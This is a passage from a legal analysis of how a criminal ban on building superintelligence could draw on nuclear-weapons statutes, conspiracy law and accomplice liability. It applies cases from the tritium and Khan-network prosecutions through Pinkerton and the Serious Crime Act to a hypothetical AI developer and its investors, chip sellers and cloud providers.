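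An undercover agent could approach AI researchers in much the same way, posing as an investor who wants a superintelligence. The recordings would be good evidence of intent, and the agent would not have to reveal anything dangerous. If the agent's money had created the plan, however, the researchers could plead entrapment. A prosecutor of the example company would also have few other charges to bring if the main charge looked risky. Most of what the Mascheronis admitted was criminal because the information was classified or belonged to the government, whereas the stage 4 algorithm belongs to the company and no law classifies it. Of the crimes in these pleas, only lying to the FBI would easily apply to the company's case.

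### A tritium shipment to Pakistan

A German case shows how one court treated a supplier whose contribution was tiny and did not work. The defendant was a chemist who ran the tritium laboratory at the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics and advised a German firm dealing with Pakistan's atomic authority. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that makes nuclear weapons more powerful, though manufacturers also use it in luminous paint and tubes.

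In 1984 the Pakistanis ordered 8,000 curies of tritium, about 0.8 grams, to test a plant that would handle the gas. The chemist knew that they were interested in weapons, but he thought such a small delivery was harmless because he understood that a hydrogen bomb needed 100 grams. He helped the firm's manager find a Swiss supplier and advised a maker of luminous tubes that was acting as a front. The manager obtained export licences by lying about the purpose and flew the tritium to Karachi in 1985 and 1986. The gas turned out to be too impure for military use.

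Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH 1992) upheld the chemist's conviction for aiding an attempted unlicensed export of war weapons. It applied an older general offence because section 19 dates from 1990. He received a suspended sentence of 13 months, which also covered his part in a breach of trust. The trial court had been lenient partly because it assumed the export office had failed to refer the application for proper scrutiny.

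The defence had argued that a 125th of the amount needed for a bomb could not count as a weapon. The court disagreed because a buyer can get the rest from other suppliers and better designs may need less. (Some fission bombs needed only about four grams of tritium.) Both reasons apply well to computing. The example company could order 1,000 chips from each of 100 sellers, and its stage 4 algorithm halves the number it needs.

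A rule with no minimum quantity worked for tritium because the law exempted civilian uses and very few people handled the gas anyway. The same rule for computing would cover every telephone. A ban on AI would need a minimum quantity and a rule that adds together related buyers' orders.

### The suppliers of the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of engineers and trading companies. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship, the BBC China, that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its programme without ever having built a bomb, so every prosecution that followed was for helping an unfinished weapons programme.

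German prosecutors accused the engineer Gotthard Lerch of helping to equip Libya's enrichment plant. His trial in Mannheim collapsed in 2006 in a dispute over evidence that the defence had not seen. At a second trial, in Stuttgart in 2008, he confessed as part of a deal and received five and a half years in prison, with credit for time already spent in custody.

**Switzerland.** Friedrich Tinner and his sons, Urs and Marco, had worked for Khan and later also for the CIA. In 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of files in the case, including designs for nuclear weapons, saying they were too dangerous to keep. The prosecution continued with the remaining evidence. In September 2012 a federal court approved a plea deal that sentenced Urs to 50 months, Marco to 41 months and their father to a suspended 24 months. The brothers had already spent years in custody and did not return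 to prison.

**South Africa.** In September 2004 police found 11 shipping containers of equipment for feeding uranium gas into Libya's centrifuges at a factory south of Johannesburg. The factory's owner, Johan Meyer, became a state witness, and prosecutors dropped the charges against him. Gerhard Wisser, a German businessman, pleaded guilty in 2007. He received a suspended sentence of 18 years and three years of correctional supervision, and had to forfeit several million euros. His colleague Daniel Geiges received a suspended sentence of 13 years in 2008.

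Khan himself confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

These were suppliers to one of the worst cases of nuclear proliferation on record, and even Urs Tinner spent only a little over four years in custody. This leniency is understandable, because evidence was spread over several countries, intelligence agencies did not want to disclose theirs, and a cooperating defendant can be more useful than an imprisoned one. But a supplier who saw these outcomes would not have feared the maximum sentence very much.

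Slow prosecution would be a bigger problem for a ban on superintelligence than for nuclear weapons laws. Nearly eight years passed between Urs Tinner's arrest and his sentence, enough time for the example company to complete its main run 24 times. Stopping the ship did more to end Libya's project than any of the trials. A ban would have to let officials seize chips and switch off a training run as soon as they had good grounds for suspicion.

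The destroyed Swiss files illustrate the difficulty of keeping dangerous evidence secure. If the police seize partly trained weights, the court needs a way to examine them without letting anybody copy them. Courts in nuclear cases have at least had decades of practice with secret evidence.

### Fissile material and computing power

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are extremely hard to make, few people have a legitimate reason to own them, and international inspectors keep accounts of civilian stocks in most countries. Even the tritium order was conspicuous, because the Pakistanis were asking for more than a quarter of the roughly 30,000 curies that West Germany's civilian users needed in all of 1980.

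German law treats a part as a nuclear weapon if it is "especially designed" for one. A ban on developing superintelligence that borrowed this definition would not cover AI chips, because they are ordinary goods that manufacturers sell by the million each year for lawful uses.

The contrast is easy to exaggerate. Very few firms can make the most advanced chips, and 100,000 of them in one place need well over 100 megawatts of electricity, so officials could probably find the site of the main run. They would have much more trouble finding the pilot run, which 1,000 chips could complete in about 35 days. Once a model exists, anyone with access can copy the weights in hours without removing the original, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the owner's stock.

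### The missing design

Physicists have known how to build a nuclear weapon since 1945, so an expert witness could read Mascheroni's 132 pages and tell a jury whether they would help someone build one. No expert could confidently judge whether a document would help someone build a superintelligence, because nobody knows what the finished design looks like.

This makes the British definition of participation risky to copy. A ban modeled on it would punish any act that facilitates another's capability to produce a superintelligence, if the person has "reason to believe" it will have that effect. A lecturer who teaches a course on training large models has some reason to believe that former students will use it at companies like this one. So does a researcher who publishes a way to save memory. The same wording would expose a large part of the AI profession to prosecution, whereas in the nuclear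 field it exposes a small number of specialists, most of whom know which work is sensitive.

The American requirement of knowledge is safer, but the ban still has to specify what the accused must know. No engineer at the example company can know that the main run will produce a superintelligence, although an engineer who has read the founders' paper knows that this is the aim. The 20-year statute defines a nuclear weapons programme as a "program or plan" to develop, acquire or produce a weapon, so the prosecution has to prove the plan but not that the weapon would work. A ban could define a superintelligence programme in the same way. The founders would then have a programme at stage 1, and employees would be guilty if they knowingly worked on it. Like a preparation offence, this offence would not cover the chief executive.

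### Bombs that governments allow themselves

None of these statutes bans nuclear weapons altogether. Section 2122 exempts the US government's programme, which Counsel Stack's *Authority of Commission* traces to a power to research and produce atomic weapons. In Britain, the secretary of state can authorise any act that section 47 would otherwise forbid. Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own, but its ban exempts weapons controlled by its NATO allies.

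These exceptions make sense if the danger is that the wrong people will have the weapon. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think nobody could control it, so in their view a minister's permission would not make it safer. A drafter who copied section 47 in full would give a minister the power to license the superintelligence the law is meant to prevent.

Deleting the exception may not be enough to bind the government, because American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government, and British courts presume that an Act does not bind the Crown. If legislators want a ban to cover the armed forces and the laboratories that work for them, they should write that into the text. Even then, the ban may be hard to enforce against them, because governments rarely prosecute themselves.

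### The line between civilian and military work

Nuclear law can be harsh towards weapons because it allows power stations. Under section 2131 of the US Code, a company may own or run a reactor only with a licence. Willfully operating without one carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the offender intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Prosecutors can therefore charge somebody with running a secret reactor without proving that it was for a bomb.

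The boundary also has a physical basis. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. The boundary is imperfect because the same centrifuges can produce both, but an inspector can measure the enrichment of a sample.

AI has no known equivalent to that sample, because counting operations and testing a model's abilities are both less reliable. A licensing requirement would still help, since it is easier to prove that a company ran 10^27 operations without permission than to prove why it ran them.

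### Provisions worth copying

Some less prominent parts of these statutes would suit a ban on superintelligence better than their penalties would. Under section 47, a nuclear explosive device counts as a weapon even if nobody intends to use it as one, so planning to dig a canal with it is no defence. Clause 7 of ControlAI's draft already applies the same principle to work intended to be beneficial.

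The British Act also protects a person who finds that they have a nuclear weapon and takes all reasonable steps to tell the authorities as soon as they reasonably can. A similar defence would be practical for AI, because a company might discover in testing that a model it had downloaded was a banned system, and it would need a safe way to report it. The British defence covers possession and transfer but not development, so developers who unexpectedly found that their own model was banned would still need something like clause 23 of ControlAI's draft.

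German law exempts acts that are both suitable and intended for protection against nuclear weapons, or for their destruction by the competent authorities. A ban on AI could exempt safety research on the same terms. The suitability requirement matters because almost any developer could sincerely claim to be building a powerful model to study its dangers. A court could accept that the developer was sincere and still find that a training run of 10^27 operations was not a suitable way to protect anyone.

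A prosecution under section 47 also generally needs the Attorney General's consent, a safeguard against private prosecutions that ControlAI's draft lacks.

The most useful part of the German law may be its scale of penalties. A person who develops a nuclear weapon negligently faces up to two years in prison or a fine, compared with one to five years for doing it deliberately. Few people are likely to develop a bomb through carelessness, but with AI, an unintended result is one of the main things that supporters of a ban fear. Yet the British draft would expose a reckless chief executive to the same life sentence as the founders. A separate, lower maximum for recklessness would punish her without treating her as though she had wanted the result.

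## Charging several organisations with conspiracy

At stage 1 the founders have a signed paper and $5 billion but have not trained anything, so a charge of attempt would probably fail. A charge of conspiracy could succeed, because the agreement itself is the crime. Conspiracy also suits large AI projects, since a developer usually depends on other organisations for money, computing power or research.

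### What the prosecution must prove

In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Criminal Law Act 1977* makes it conspiracy to agree on a course of conduct that, if carried out as intended, will "necessarily amount to or involve" an offence by at least one of the parties. The founders intend to build a superintelligence, which is the offence, so they are guilty of conspiracy as soon as they sign. ControlAI's draft does not need a conspiracy clause, and has none, because section 3 of the 1977 Act would apply the draft's maximum sentence of life imprisonment to conspiracy too. Under the Act, if the only two founders were married to each other, neither would be guilty of conspiring with the other.

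The general federal conspiracy offence is in section 371 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Conspiracy to commit offense or to defraud United States* (2022). It requires an agreement between two or more people to commit a federal crime, and "any act to effect the object of the conspiracy" by one of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Conspiracy Law* (2020) explains that this overt act can be lawful in itself, and that one member's act is enough to convict them all. The founders' first email to an investor would meet the overt act requirement.

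The maximum sentence under section 371 is five years. Sanders and Casar's summary of the US bill does not mention conspiracy. If the bill has no conspiracy clause, the founders would face up to five years for agreeing to build a superintelligence, and the bill's 20 years for an attempt once they took a substantial step. An organisation's fine would normally be capped at $500,000, or 0.01 per cent of what the founders raised, although a court can impose up to twice the gain or loss from the crime.

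When Congress revised the criminal code in 1948, it kept separate conspiracy provisions for some crimes because the five-year maximum sentence under the general conspiracy statute was too low for them. A ban on developing superintelligence could have its own conspiracy provision too, but the drafters should decide whether to require an overt act. A federal appeals court counted at least 15 conspiracy provisions for non-violent federal crimes that require one and at least 99 that do not. If the provision doesn't mention an overt act, judges may well hold that the agreement is enough.

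Under section 5.03 of the Model Penal Code, a person is guilty of conspiracy if, with the purpose of promoting or facilitating a crime, he agrees with others that one of them will commit or attempt it, or agrees to help them plan or commit it. The Code requires an overt act only for less serious crimes.

The Code and federal law differ on undercover agents. In a federal case, an agent who poses as an investor, as the FBI's agent posed as a Venezuelan official at Los Alamos, does not count as a conspirator, because he only pretends to agree. The founders could still be guilty of conspiring with each other, but a lone researcher who agreed only with the agent could not be guilty of conspiracy. Under the Code the researcher would be guilty, because guilt depends on what each person agreed to, even if the other party was pretending.

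### Four partners in one project

Suppose the example company brings in three other organisations before it orders its chips.

| Partner | What it promises | What it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Example company | To carry out the training runs | Its founders wrote the plan |
| Second laboratory | Research on more efficient training, which leads to the stage 4 algorithm | Its directors signed the plan |
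| Investor | $2 billion of the $5 billion, in return for a share of the profits | It has read the plan but has never heard of the second laboratory |
| Cloud company | To house and run the 100,000 chips at its usual price | It thinks the chips are for an office assistant |

The cloud company has not agreed to build a superintelligence, so it is not part of the conspiracy. It would join if its executives read the plan and accepted a share of the profits. (If they learned the purpose and simply kept selling at the usual price, complicity might fit better, because it requires no agreement, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2482 Pinkerton vs Aiding and Abetting* points out.)

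The investor and the second laboratory have each agreed with the example company but not with each other. They can still belong to the same conspiracy, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Blumenthal v. United States* (1947) shows. In wartime San Francisco, the hidden owner of about 4,000 cases of whiskey sold them through a licensed distributor and a group of salesmen. Buyers paid $24.50 a case by cheque, just under the legal ceiling of $25.27, and another $30 to $40 in cash. Prosecutors had not shown that the salesmen knew the hidden owner existed, and the salesmen argued that there had been two separate agreements.

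The court treated the agreements as steps in forming a single conspiracy. Each salesman knew that the consignment was larger than his own share and that others must be helping to sell it. The investor is in a similar position, because it knows that $2 billion does not cover the whole project and that somebody has to do the research, although it need not know who.

The result changes if the investor backs eight laboratories, each racing to build superintelligence before the others. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), a broker named Simon Brown obtained government-insured home improvement loans for people who wanted the money for other things. Prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, but the evidence showed at least eight separate groups whose only connection was Brown. The court compared them to the spokes of a wheel without a rim, and reversed the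 convictions even though the appeals court had thought the defendants were clearly guilty.

The eight laboratories have even less in common than Brown's borrowers, because the borrowers did not care about one another's loans, while each laboratory wants the other seven to fail. The investor has therefore joined eight separate conspiracies, and a prosecutor who charged the whole industry with a single conspiracy would risk losing every conviction on appeal. If the investor made the laboratories pool their results and share the profits of whichever succeeded, that arrangement could supply the missing rim, connecting the laboratories in a single conspiracy.

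### Liability for a partner's crimes

In federal cases, a conspirator can also be guilty of crimes that a partner commits. The brothers Walter and Daniel Pinkerton had a scheme to evade federal taxes on whiskey. Walter committed the offences alone, some of them while Daniel was in prison for something else. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Daniel's convictions for these offences in *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946) because the brothers had agreed on the scheme and Daniel had never withdrawn. The rule does not cover a crime that falls outside the plan, does nothing to further it, or was not reasonably foreseeable.

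Suppose the company's pilot model can hack into networks, one of the traits that the US bill forbids. The investor could be guilty of developing a banned system even though none of its staff has written any code. Its executives' maximum sentence could rise from five years to 20. They would have a better defence if somebody at the second laboratory broke into a rival's office to steal an algorithm, since a jury might find the break-in unforeseeable.

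The drafters of the Model Penal Code rejected the *Pinkerton* rule, according to Wiki Law School's *Pinkerton v. United States*. NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, objects that judges created the rule without any decision by Congress. English law has no general equivalent, and since *R v Jogee* (2016) prosecutors have had to prove that an accomplice intended to assist or encourage the crime. Foreseeing the crime is only evidence of that intention. For superintelligence, Clause 22 of ControlAI's draft would go further than *Pinkerton* by treating an individual who participates in activities that contribute to another person's offence as having committed it, even if the two never agreed on anything, unless the individual can establish a defence.

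### When the project fails or a partner leaves

A conspiracy does not end just because its goal has become unreachable. In *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003), police stopped a truck full of drugs in Nevada, seized the load and had the drivers continue to a shopping mall in Idaho, where two men came to collect the truck. The appeals court ruled that a conspiracy ends once the police have defeated it, so nobody can join it afterwards. The Supreme Court rejected that rule because the agreement itself is the crime, and the danger it creates does not depend on one delivery. Similarly, an investor who joined the conspiracy a week after officials secretly intercepted the company's chip order would still be guilty.

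To withdraw from a conspiracy, a member has to make the departure clear to the others or report the scheme to the authorities, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Calvin Smith, who spent the last six years of a drug conspiracy in prison, argued that he had left the conspiracy too long ago to be charged. In *Smith v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court held that he had to prove his withdrawal and that inactivity was not enough.

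If the second laboratory tells its partners in writing after stage 4 that it is leaving, it avoids liability for what they do later, including the main run. The time limit for prosecuting the laboratory also starts to run. But it remains guilty of the conspiracy it joined, as it would in England.

Section 5.03(6) of the Model Penal Code offers a complete defence to a person who "thwarted the success of the conspiracy" and renounced it completely and voluntarily. The letter would not be enough, since the others could carry on with the stage 4 algorithm. A laboratory cannot take back an idea it has shared, as an investor can sometimes take back its money. The laboratory's best chance would be to report the project in time for officials to stop it. Read literally, the defence would fail if the officials ignored the report.

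That is a poor rule for a ban on superintelligence, because a partner that leaves early can tell the authorities who the others are and where the chips are. It would be better to protect a partner that reports promptly and hands over what it knows, even if officials then fail to act.

### Agreeing to build "the most capable model possible"

Careful partners would probably not write "superintelligence" in their contract. They might agree only to build "the most capable model possible".

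The English case *R v Reed* (1982) gives two examples of conditional agreements. In the first, two people agree to drive from London to Edinburgh in a time they can manage legally only if traffic is exceptionally light. They have not conspired to speed, because they might carry out the plan without speeding. In the second, two people agree to rob a bank if it looks safe when they arrive. They have conspired to rob it, because they intend to do so if it looks safe.

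Partners who want a better product, and would be content with a model well short of superintelligence, resemble the drivers, but those who want a superintelligence if their money and method allow it resemble the robbers, even if their contract is vague. Under the US bill's first definition, partners who agree to build a system that beats people at most tasks, whatever they call it, have agreed to commit the crime.

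The first group may still be reckless, but recklessness is harder to prosecute as a conspiracy. Under section 1(2) of the *Criminal Law Act 1977*, conspirators must intend or know any fact on which the offence depends, even if a person acting alone could be guilty without knowing it. In *R v Saik* (2006), the House of Lords quashed a money changer's conviction for conspiring to launder money because he had only suspected that the cash came from crime. By the same reasoning, partners who only suspect that their project carries a substantial risk would probably not be guilty of conspiring to commit the recklessness offence in ControlAI's draft, though they could be guilty of the offence itself once they started work.

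### Agreements made before the ban

Some organisations would already be working together on superintelligence when a ban took effect. Their agreements were lawful when they made them, but conspiracy is a continuing offence. American courts allow a conviction if the agreement began before the new law and continued under it, provided that the jury could not have convicted on the earlier conduct alone. The House of Lords also treated conspiracy as continuing in *DPP v Doot* (1973). Signing a contract before the ban would therefore not protect partners who were still working towards a superintelligence after it took effect.

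A passive partner is a harder case. Suppose the investor paid its $2 billion in January and has done nothing since. Because a conspirator remains a member while inactive, a prosecutor could argue that the investor belonged to a criminal conspiracy from 1 March. The investor would reply that it had never agreed to break any law. A court should require some evidence that the investor still supported the project after that date, such as voting its shares in favour of the main run.

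A legislature could avoid the dispute by letting partners withdraw in writing before the ban begins. ControlAI's draft would allow three months, which is enough time to give written notice. The partners' contracts should not stop them, because courts do not ordinarily hold people to promises that have become illegal to perform.

### Companies with a published mission

Some companies have publicly announced that they aim to develop superintelligence. The founders of Safe Superintelligence, for example, said at its launch that a safe superintelligence would be its only product. Publishing a mission is not itself a conspiracy, because a conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people. But a company's founders can conspire with each other, and the company can be criminally liable for what they do on its behalf. If they kept the same mission after a ban and continued the work, a prosecutor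 could easily identify their common goal. Calling the planned system "safe" would not give them a defence under ControlAI's draft if the system met the draft's definition of superintelligence, because the draft rules out defences based on voluntary safety commitments.

However, two organisations that both say they are developing superintelligence may have different goals. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2025 about "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own aims. If Meta and Safe Superintelligence built a data centre together, they would not necessarily have agreed to develop the same kind of system.

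If a company's board drops the goal of developing superintelligence and stops the work before the ban starts, the company's old announcement describes a lawful ambition that it has given up. The original agreement continues if the board only changes the wording on the company's website.

### Laboratories that share safety research

Rival developers sometimes cooperate on safety, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 when they tested each other's models and published the results. Even if a ban had been in force and both companies had been secretly building a superintelligence, their agreement to run these tests would not alone have made them partners in one project. The agreement's object was to find faults, and each company's development work would have remained a separate spoke, as in *Kotteakos*.

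The answer could be different if the safety work removed the last obstacle. Suppose the founders refuse to start the main run until they can make the model obey instructions, and another laboratory gives them a method so that they can go ahead. That laboratory has agreed to help build a superintelligence, even though its contribution is a safety technique.

It would often be unclear whether an exchange between competitors counted as conspiracy, so lawyers would probably advise their clients to stop talking to each other. That would be a bad result for a law concerned with safety. A ban could state that sharing test results, warnings or safeguards is not conspiracy unless the person intends to help somebody develop a superintelligence. This would add little to the law of conspiracy as written, but engineers could understand it without legal advice.

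### Justice Jackson's warning

Judges have complained about conspiracy charges for at least a century. In 1925 a conference of senior federal judges objected that prosecutors were using the charges to turn minor offences into felonies and to bring in improper evidence. The best-known criticism is Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Krulewitch v. United States* (1949). The Supreme Court reversed a conviction in that case because the trial judge had let the jury hear a remark that an alleged conspirator made after the conspiracy had ended. Jackson agreed with the reversal and called the modern crime of conspiracy "so vague that it almost defies definition".

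He also worried that jurors in these trials may assume every defendant is guilty. They hear about the acts and statements of people whom a defendant may never have met, and somebody in the group has usually done something wrong. In a trial of the four partners, the investor could spend weeks listening to what the second laboratory's researchers had said to one another.

The usual reply is that groups are more dangerous than individuals. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Callanan v. United States* (1961) that people who act together are more likely to succeed and less likely to give up. Jackson himself accepted much of this. He thought the law needed some form of conspiracy offence because the combined resources of many people are more dangerous and harder to police than those of a lone wrongdoer.

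The reply is stronger for superintelligence than for whiskey. No one can buy 100,000 chips on a salary, and once several organisations have committed billions, one founder's doubts are unlikely to stop the project. But each new partner adds another person who might go to the police. The threat of a conspiracy charge gives that person a reason to report before the others do, provided that the law rewards the first to report.

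The danger of groups justifies punishing partners for the aim they share, but it is a much weaker reason to convict an investor, under the *Pinkerton* rule, of every foreseeable crime that another conspirator commits. Congress could give the ban its own conspiracy offence, with a maximum sentence above five years, and require both an overt act and an intention to develop a superintelligence. It could also exclude the *Pinkerton* rule. The founders would still be guilty at stage 1, when they sent the first email asking for money.

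## Reaching suppliers of chips, computing power, money and staff

The founders need a lot of help from people who never join their agreement, so a ban needs rules for suppliers as well as partners. The same sale may be innocent or criminal depending on whether the supplier wants the project to succeed, knows about it but doesn't care whether it succeeds, or only suspects it exists.

Consider four suppliers to the example company:

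- A chip seller fills the order for 100,000 chips at stage 2. At $30,000 a chip, the order is worth $3 billion.
- A cloud provider carries out a tenth of the main run, 10^26 operations, on its own machines.
- An investor puts $50 million into the $5 billion round.
- A recruiter finds 20 researchers and earns a fee for each one the company hires.

### Wanting a crime and knowing about it

The defendant in *United States v. Peoni* (1938) sold counterfeit banknotes to a man who resold them. Prosecutors charged Peoni with helping the second buyer possess them. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, reversed the conviction. He held that an accomplice must take part in the crime as something he "wishes to bring about", and Peoni had no interest in the notes once he had his money.

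The same court applied this thinking to ordinary goods in *United States v. Falcone* (1940), when it threw out the conspiracy convictions of merchants who had sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers. The Supreme Court agreed with the result, but on the narrower ground that prosecutors had not shown that the merchants knew of any conspiracy.

Three years later the Supreme Court upheld a supplier's conviction in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*. A mail-order drug company had sold morphine to a doctor in a small South Carolina town. Federal officials had told the company that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. This doctor was buying at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, about 300 times that amount of morphine. The court relied on the size of the orders, the company's bulk discounts and the fact that morphine, unlike sugar, was a restricted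 product.

A single order for chips on the open market looks more like the sugar sales. If a ban required a permit for large orders, and the seller ignored the missing permit and offered the founders a discount, the order would look more like the morphine sales.

The Supreme Court has not settled whether a seller is liable if he knows that a buyer will use his goods in a crime but does not care. *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) concerned a drug deal at which somebody fired a gun. The court held that a person who actively takes part in a crime, knowing fully what it involves, also intends it, provided that he learned the facts in time to walk away. But a footnote left open the case of a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". The chip seller is in much the same position.

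Two later civil cases favour suppliers with many customers. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued three technology companies because Islamic State had used their platforms. The companies allegedly knew this but treated the group like any other user, and the court unanimously rejected the claim. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. The court unanimously rejected this claim too, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers did more than fail to stop some bad dealers. By this reasoning, a cloud provider does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some customer is probably breaking the ban, though it is at greater risk of liability if it knows which customer.

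Section 2.06(3) of the Model Penal Code requires an accomplice to have the "purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offence. An early draft would also have covered people who knowingly gave substantial help, but the American Law Institute, the lawyers' body that wrote the Code, rejected that provision. English law is stricter with suppliers. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator let an overloaded lorry leave for the public road, and the court upheld his employer's conviction as an accomplice. One of the judges, Devlin, said that a man who sells a gun knowing that the buyer will commit murder can be guilty even if he cares only about the profit.

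The argument for requiring purpose is that shopkeepers should not have to police their customers. This is persuasive for sugar, which the distillers could have bought anywhere, but much less so for an order of 100,000 chips. Few firms can fill such an order, and a seller who is indifferent to the founders' project helps them as much as one who supports it. A ban could require purpose for ordinary goods and services, such as electricity or catering, but only knowledge for large supplies of chips and computing power. This would revive the Code's rejected draft, but only for a small group of companies that can afford lawyers.

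### Why an accomplice depends on somebody else's crime

The federal accomplice statute, section 2 of title 18, applies automatically to every federal crime, but prosecutors must prove that somebody committed the underlying crime. If the ban makes attempt a crime, proving an attempt is enough.

A supplier may escape liability as an accomplice if the police act early. Suppose the chip seller wants a superintelligence and delivers the chips at stage 2, in a country that bans only the finished system and uses the English test for attempt. The founders may not commit an attempt until the main run begins, and the seller is not an accomplice until they do. If the police arrest the founders during the scaling experiments, the seller has helped with nothing that counts as a crime under the ban.

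Section 5.01(3) of the Model Penal Code addresses part of this problem. A person who tries to help another commit a crime, in a way that would make him an accomplice if the crime took place, is guilty of an attempt even if the other person never tries to commit it. A seller who wants a superintelligence built would therefore be guilty on delivery, but one who merely knows about the plan would not, because the seller must still act with the purpose of promoting the crime.

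### The Serious Crime Act 2007

England has the broadest general solution. Under section 44 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, intending to do so. Section 45 replaces the intention with a belief that the crime will be committed and that the act will help. Section 46 covers a person who believes that at least one of several crimes will follow but does not know which. All three sections apply even if nobody commits the crime, and the maximum sentence is ordinarily the same as for the crime itself.

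Prosecutors have used these sections against suppliers. In *R v Sadique* (2013), the Court of Appeal upheld the section 46 conviction of a man who had supplied chemicals that dealers use to dilute drugs.

Hardly anybody can be confident that a particular superintelligence project will work, but section 45 can still apply, because under section 49(7) a supplier need only believe that the crime will be committed if certain conditions are met. A chip seller who thinks "they will build it if their method works" probably meets this test, but one who thinks "they might be building office software or they might not" does not.

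Section 50 protects a person who proves that they acted reasonably, and courts must consider the seriousness of the expected crime and the person's purpose. The standard example is a motorist who changes lanes to let a speeding driver pass. A cloud provider would have an equally good defence if it kept the founders' machines running for two days because the police wanted to gather evidence. The defence would be poor if the provider did so because the contract was profitable, given how serious a ban's supporters think the danger is.

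### Criminal facilitation in New York

New York punishes helpers who are less committed to the crime through the offence of criminal facilitation. Under section 115.00 of its Penal Law, a person commits this offence if he believes it "probable" that he is helping someone who intends to commit a crime, and his conduct gives that person the means or opportunity and in fact helps that person commit a felony. This is a misdemeanour with a maximum of 364 days in jail, but it becomes a felony if the crime he helps with is among the most serious.

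This offence lowers the required mental state from purpose to a belief in probability, and lowers the penalty accordingly. But it still requires the other person to commit a felony, so it would cover the chip seller at stage 2 only if the founders' early work was already a felony. A precursor offence would solve this by making that early work a felony.

### Solicitation and the recruiter

Section 5.02 of the Model Penal Code limits solicitation to requests for specific criminal conduct, made with the purpose of promoting the crime. Because the request is enough, a recruiter could commit the offense each time they ask a researcher to take part, even if no one has started work.

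The recruiter's best defence is that she wanted only her fees. That defence is weaker for her than for the chip seller, because she earns nothing unless the researchers agree to join the project. If she has read the founders' paper and tells candidates what they will be building, a jury could easily find that she wanted them to build it. She has not asked anyone to commit a crime if she knows only that the company trains large models.

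The general federal solicitation statute, section 373 of title 18, covers only crimes involving physical force, so Congress would need to put solicitation in the ban itself. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), prosecutors charged a man who had falsely promised immigrants citizenship through adult adoption. The statute they used punishes anyone who "encourages or induces" a noncitizen to stay in the country illegally. Read literally, those words could cover a grandmother who begs her noncitizen family not to leave. The Supreme Court upheld the statute by reading them as technical terms for solicitation and facilitation, which require a purpose. Two justices dissented, arguing that the majority had rewritten the law. If the ban said "solicits, with the purpose that the other person develop a superintelligence", courts would not have to infer the purpose requirement.

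### How the rules treat different suppliers

The table compares these rules with clause 7 of the UK bill, which makes facilitating a superintelligence an offence in its own right.

| Rule | Supplier wants the crime | Knows but does not care | Only suspects | Must the developer commit a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal complicity | Guilty | Unsettled | Not guilty | Yes |
| Model Penal Code | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | No, if the supplier is charged with attempt |
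| Serious Crime Act 2007 | Guilty | Guilty unless acting reasonably | Not guilty | No |
| New York facilitation | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty if the crime seemed probable | Yes |
| UK bill, clause 7 | Guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty if reckless | No |

American courts generally treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, not mere suspicion. A person is deliberately ignorant if they believe a fact is highly probable and take steps to avoid confirming it. A sales director who tells the founders not to send her their business plan may therefore make her legal position worse.

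The cloud provider runs a risk that the chip seller does not, because the seller cannot take the chips back once they are delivered. If the provider learns the truth on day 30, it still has 90 days to switch the machines off, which is the chance to walk away that mattered in *Rosemond*. Its contracts should give it the right to switch them off.

The investor may be the easiest to convict under *Peoni*. A seller is paid whether or not the project works, but an investor's shares gain value if it succeeds, so an investor who has read the plan has a reason to want the result. She could reply that she expected her return to come from the office assistant. A bank that lent at a fixed rate would have a stronger argument. If she invested through a fund and never saw the plan, she would not be guilty under any of the general rules.

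### Registers and suspicion reports under clause 12

Clause 12 of ControlAI's draft would also let the home secretary designate firms that produce, supply or control computing power, giving priority to those with a significant share of the national supply. Designated firms would have to keep a register of how much computing power each customer receives and for what purpose. They would also have to file regular returns showing their total capacity and the share going to their largest customers.

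The returns could be very useful, because an inspector who saw one customer taking a large part of a provider's capacity would know which customer to investigate without reading anybody's emails. The register is weaker, because a provider must record the purpose only "so far as is known" to it, and the clause does not require it to ask. A bank opening an account must find out much more about its customer.

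Every provider, designated or not, must report if it knows or suspects that its computing power is being used in connection with an offence under the Act. A provider that fails to report without a reasonable excuse faces a civil penalty, which depends partly on how far the failure foreseeably contributed to the risk. A supplier that gives false information to conceal something commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

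Britain's money-laundering rules have two features that clause 12 lacks. A bank employee who warns a customer about a suspicion report can commit an offence, but nothing in clause 12 stops a cloud provider from telling the founders about its report. A bank can also ask the authorities for consent to go ahead with a suspicious transaction, and that consent protects it from prosecution. Under ControlAI's draft, if a provider reported its suspicion and kept the machines running while it waited for a reply, the report might be the best evidence that it was reckless.

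Clause 22, which makes individuals liable for contributing to someone else's offence, adds to that danger for the provider's staff. An individual can escape liability only by showing that they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid contributing. An account manager who reports a suspicion can hardly show that she could not have known. The draft should say that a prompt report, followed by compliance with any official instructions, is a complete defence.

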